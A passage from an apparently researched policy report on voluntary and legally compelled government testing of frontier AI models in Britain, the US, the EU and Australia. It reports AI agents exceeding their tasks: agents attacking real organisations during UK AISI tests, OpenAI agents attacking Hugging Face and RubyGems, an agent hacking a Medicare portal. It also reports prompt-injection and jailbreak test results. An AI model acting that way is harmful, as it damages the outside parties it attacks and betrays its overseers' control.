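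American officials have described the arrangement similarly. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that President Trump assigned CAISI to work with American developers to protect the private sector from security risks, and that CAISI had "assisted American AI developers" for the past year. Before August 2026, OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A company that accepted testing only to avoid criticism would have no obvious reason to want the testers better funded, except perhaps the hope that a stronger voluntary system would make a law seem unnecessary.

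Companies also gain a credential from government testing. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names both governments' testers among the organisations that have evaluated its models. In its system card for o1, OpenAI said that the two institutes had tested a version of the model, but that their evaluations were "not included in this report".

A credential improves a company's reputation, so this motive overlaps with the argument for informal pressure. But a company might want the credential even if nobody criticised companies without one. In the formula for the company's decision, the credential adds to *B*, the direct benefit of the test, rather than to *R*, the reputational damage from refusing.

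Neither the credential nor the fear of criticism explains the depth of the 2025 work very well. A company could have said that governments had tested its model after giving them only a few days with a nearly finished version. OpenAI and Anthropic instead shared safeguard designs and committed engineers' time for months, probably because they valued the repairs or believed in the work. But they publicised this access in September 2025, so they may also have expected some credit for its depth.

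### Short tests, late results and no veto

A shallower testing arrangement can miss some of a model's abilities, as the o1 test shows. The early version that OpenAI supplied often had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their prompts and ran the full set of tests, but problems remained, so they made further changes and ran everything again, all within the limited period. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher. US AISI and UK AISI also told readers not to treat the results as an indication that the model was safe or fit for release.

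Testing budgets matter as well as the number of days, because a model often does better when testers spend more on computing power. Mythos was still improving when it reached the spending limit on UK AISI's simulated attacks. In July 2026 the institute warned that lower-budget tests may understate what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). To gain time before a launch, the institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier model that closely resembles the final one, but nobody has settled how similar the two would need to be.

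OpenAI received the o1 findings before the launch on 5 December 2024, but the public did not see them until 18 December. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October that year, and UK AISI announced the joint test results on 19 November. Journalists and customers therefore could not use either set of results to question the companies at launch, when criticism would have mattered most.

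UK AISI also withheld all of its biology findings on o1. Such findings might help someone make a weapon, so there is a good case for secrecy. But outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy only protected the public or also spared OpenAI some bad publicity.

The testers also cannot stop a launch. The Star reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini, both of which are on sale. The published accounts of the six tests include no case of a company postponing a release because of the findings.

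An accident in July 2026 also gave companies a new reason to limit access. The UK AI Security Institute was testing AI agents with an open internet connection and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. It had changed its security arrangements by October, but a company that does not want to hand over a version without safeguards can now give a safety reason for refusing.

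### Testers who need the next model

Testers who want access to a company's next model have a reason not to criticise the company in public. But if they protect their access by keeping quiet about companies' refusals, they weaken one of the pressures that helped them get it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test for. On the same page, it says that they can improve safety by acting as "a constructive partner to frontier AI developers", a role in tension with that independence.

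The institute has taken steps to keep personal interests out of its work. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading towards $900 billion by the time of The Star's report, so selling was expensive. Many staff also turned down multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies for government salaries of up to £145,000. These sacrifices are good evidence that the testers are not working for the companies' benefit, but the institute still depends on the companies for access to their next models.

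UK AISI has been willing to criticise models publicly. In May 2024 it reported that even basic attacks could defeat the safeguards of the models it had tested. On 28 September 2026 it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models. News of the White House's request to keep new models from UK AISI had broken four days earlier. A body that put access first might have delayed the finding, but the institute may have felt that it had less access left to lose.

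UK AISI doesn't appear to have criticised any company for refusing a test, even when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. It may have had few refusals to report, since only a handful are known, but its silence would have looked much the same to outsiders if companies had refused often.

### CAISSI and the White House

The American testers have come to depend more on politicians. In November 2026, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff were reporting informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White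 House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Cairncross's office had also made the September request about UK AISI. The Information reported that the office refused in November to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the American testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. CAISSI's senior staff would therefore answer partly to an office that has restricted who may test models and what the public may know about the rules.

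CAISSI is in a weak position to resist. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its evaluations.

Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the industry. Nobody has produced an example, but outsiders would struggle to find one because no evaluations have been published. Companies can still say that CAISI tested their models, even though outsiders can't check what it found.

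Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. It might also bring more access, because companies would find it harder to refuse the White House than a small unit of the Commerce Department. Companies that agreed for that reason would be responding to official power, so their cooperation would be weak evidence of the force of public opinion.

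## How companies and countries differ, and what binding law adds

Another way to tell apart companies' motives for admitting testers is to compare companies that received similar requests, and to compare governments that have legal powers with those that don't.

### Which companies agreed, and when

In June 2023, five months before UK AISI existed, Rishi Sunak told a technology conference in London that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. His government's policy paper that March had proposed no new AI law for the time being, so the companies were hardly trying to avoid one in Britain. They may still have hoped to impress legislators in Brussels and Washington, who were more active.

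| Developer | First public promise of access | First known pre-release test or testing agreement | What had just changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | June 2023, to Britain | UK AISI, by April 2024 | Britain had set up its testing body |
| Anthropic | June 2023, to Britain | UK AISI, June 2024 | Politico had reported that most companies were withholding models |
| OpenAI | June 2023, to Britain | US agreement, August 2024 | California was close to passing SB 1047 |
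| Microsoft and xAI | November 2023, at Bletchley, in vague terms | CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Anthropic had announced Mythos, and the White House was considering compulsory sharing |
| Meta | November 2023, at Bletchley, in vague terms | None announced | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai | None to Britain or the United States specifically | None known with either | Not applicable |

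A reputation for safety fits this order better than public exposure alone, since the three early companies all had such a reputation to protect. Anthropic agreed early even though it was little known in 2023, while Meta, which has billions of users and constant press attention, has announced no government test. Meta promoted openness instead, and critics could not easily accuse it of hiding models that anyone could download.

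Leaders' stated beliefs about AI risk fit the pattern almost as well. The heads of the three early companies signed a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears. But Elon Musk had warned about dangerous AI for years, and his company, xAI, was one of the last to sign an agreement.

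Dependence on government explains more of what happened in 2026. Microsoft, Google and xAI all sell to American agencies. But xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and did not sign with CAISI until ten months later. Wanting the government's business was apparently not enough until officials also began talking about compulsory testing. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern either, because it let American officials test Fable 5 after the Pentagon had cut it off.

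A company's business model matters because governments can test a model they can download without an agreement with the company. Meta and the Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models. This no longer excuses Meta from making an agreement, because it has not published the weights of its newest model, Muse Spark.

The early companies most likely cooperated because they cared about their reputation for safety or believed in testing, while xAI and Microsoft most likely did so because of government power. But the comparison covers fewer than ten developers, and the companies with the most to lose from looking careless mostly have leaders who say they believe in testing.

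### Testing DeepSeek without its cooperation

CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test its models because the Chinese developer publishes their weights. CAISI downloaded the models, ran them on its own computers and published the results in September 2025, next to results for American models.

In one experiment, testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents read while working. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a second experiment, when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

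When a company publishes a model's weights, testers get two levels of cooperation at once. They can test the product that customers use, and they can train away its refusals to see what it can do without them. But they can't get the model before its release or see the company's internal safety information.

CAISI's report criticised DeepSeek severely and by name, and CAISI had no access to lose. It also had a political reason to be harsh, since its mission included American competitiveness and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. That makes the report weaker evidence that testers become more candid when they don't depend on a company. Bad publicity in Washington probably does little harm to a Chinese company that many customers choose because its models are cheap.

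### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

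The EU's AI Office can demand documents and information from AI companies. It can also evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code, if the documents and information are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. It can order a company to fix a model or take it off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

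Companies had to follow these rules from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, compared with more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI.

#### The code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs and follows the code has an accepted way to show that it obeys the Act. The safety chapter requires independent outside evaluations in most cases, though the evaluators can be private firms.

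OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI were among the companies that signed that summer. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

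Meta's refusal shows the difference between this system and the British one. A company that turns down UK AISI has no further obligation, but Meta still has to obey the Act and must persuade the AI Office by other means that it does. Mistral ignored its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework and faced no penalty for doing so, yet it signed a code backed by a law that could cost it at least €15 million. Signing is easy, though, and almost a year later Mistral still had not published a framework.

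#### The first uses of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in Europe, describes the Office's approach before that month as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, would not say which companies had received the requests.

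By October the press had named two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both after their systems attacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays Euronews' account that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent formal requests because it judged those documents insufficient.

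If that account is right, the two companies that have done most to help government testers still gave a regulator less than it wanted before it used its legal power. The public does not know whether they gave more afterwards. By early December the AI Office had not announced any use of its strongest powers, compulsory model evaluations and fines.

Those powers may also not apply before a model is released, which is the stage that matters most to testers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office might have to wait until a developer puts a model on the market, whereas UK AISI can examine one earlier if the developer agrees.

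The duty to report incidents has had mixed results. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. But Brando Benifei, a legislator who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

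OpenAI filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident, which was discovered later. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and that the law does not clearly define how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies had to report the Hugging Face attack but may not have to report similar incidents in future.

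### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. At the Seoul summit, companies had only promised to explain the role of governments and other outsiders, and faced no penalty if they didn't. SB 53 still allows a company to refuse all outside testers, but the company must disclose that none were involved. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

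Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The reporting deadlines in these laws apply to fewer incidents than they might appear to. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the attack on Hugging Face met every condition.

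A report also doesn't have to include much more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena add that as long as fuller disclosure is voluntary, the companies that offer it will face more scrutiny than those that say nothing.

No federal law had overridden these statutes by early December 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with national ones (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, but Congress has not passed it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections,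 though a federal standard could follow.

The bill would go further than the states in some respects. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest developers, about five companies, would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess them continuously. But the bill gives officials no power to investigate the reports they receive, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

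### The Medicare breach in Australia

Australia had no such law when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, hacks a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
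| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach, nine days after the email |

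OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government, at least 29 of them after its own security team recorded the breach. The agency's slow handling of the email added to the delay. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI probably broke no reporting rule. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* still described mandatory reporting by AI companies as something new laws might introduce. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report some breaches of the personal information they hold, but it does not place that duty on the company whose software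 broke in.

Concern for reputation may have given OpenAI reasons both to tell the government about the breach and to delay doing so. The agency apparently had not noticed the breach, so OpenAI could perhaps have stayed silent permanently. But OpenAI had already faced weeks of criticism over Hugging Face, and a company that expected the story to come out eventually would rather tell it first. No deadline prevented OpenAI from delaying.

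Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government went further and announced a firm plan, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

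Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers want a new regulator that could penalise companies for not quickly reporting cybersecurity incidents or not allowing independent checks of their models. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Ministers are also considering a crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The government hopes to legislate in 2027, so for now Australian testers depend on companies' consent.

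Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, but the breach led the government to plan compulsory testing. An AI company could conclude from this that it should report incidents sooner, or that telling a government about an incident invites regulation. A legal duty to report incidents makes it much riskier for a company to stay silent to avoid regulation.

### Voluntary and compulsory access compared

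Supporters of binding law argue that it covers companies that would otherwise refuse to cooperate and lets governments punish those that withhold information. Supporters of voluntary access argue that it starts sooner, gives testers deeper access and encourages companies to speak more freely.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Law reaches unwilling companies | The AI Act binds Meta although it refused the code. The AI Office demanded information after finding voluntary documents insufficient. | The AI Office has announced no compulsory test of a model. |
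| Law makes silence punishable | OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face but took 83 days to tell Australia about Medicare. | OpenAI filed no formal EU report on RubyGems and has received no known fine for it. |
| Voluntary access is faster | UK AISI had tested an unreleased model within about six months of its founding. | Companies decide when access starts, and Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to UK AISI only after release. |
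| Voluntary access goes deeper | In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic worked with testers for months and gave them versions without safeguards. | Only two companies are known to have done this. |
| Voluntary access is more candid | Anthropic told testers about known weaknesses in its safeguards. | Testers seldom criticise a company for refusing access. |

Speed is the strongest argument for voluntary access. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for these models until more than five years later. Britain needed only an invitation and a small team to get access. But voluntary access can end quickly, as it did in September 2026 when the White House asked American companies to hold models back from UK AISI.

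The evidence on depth is less clear, because the testers and the AI Office do different jobs. UK AISI and CAISI looked for flaws that the companies wanted to repair. The AI Office checks whether a company has broken the law, so the company's lawyers will want to limit what the office learns. Companies might be just as guarded with a voluntary tester whose findings could lead to a fine. A government could reduce the problem by keeping its technical testers separate from the officials who impose penalties, as Australia seems to intend with its institute and new regulator.

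The contrast between OpenAI's reports to Europe and Australia is also weaker evidence that law makes a difference than it first appears. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI explained its part in it, so OpenAI could not have kept that incident quiet. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it searched old records. The two responses might have differed nearly as much even if Australia had had the same law as Europe.

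A legal power may also strengthen cooperation that officials still call voluntary. A company that knows the AI Office can demand access to a model has a reason to provide it when first asked and to negotiate convenient terms. If that happens often, the Office's formal powers will seem unused even though they are the reason companies provide access. The most informative case would be a company that refused British or American testers and then received a formal European demand for the same model.
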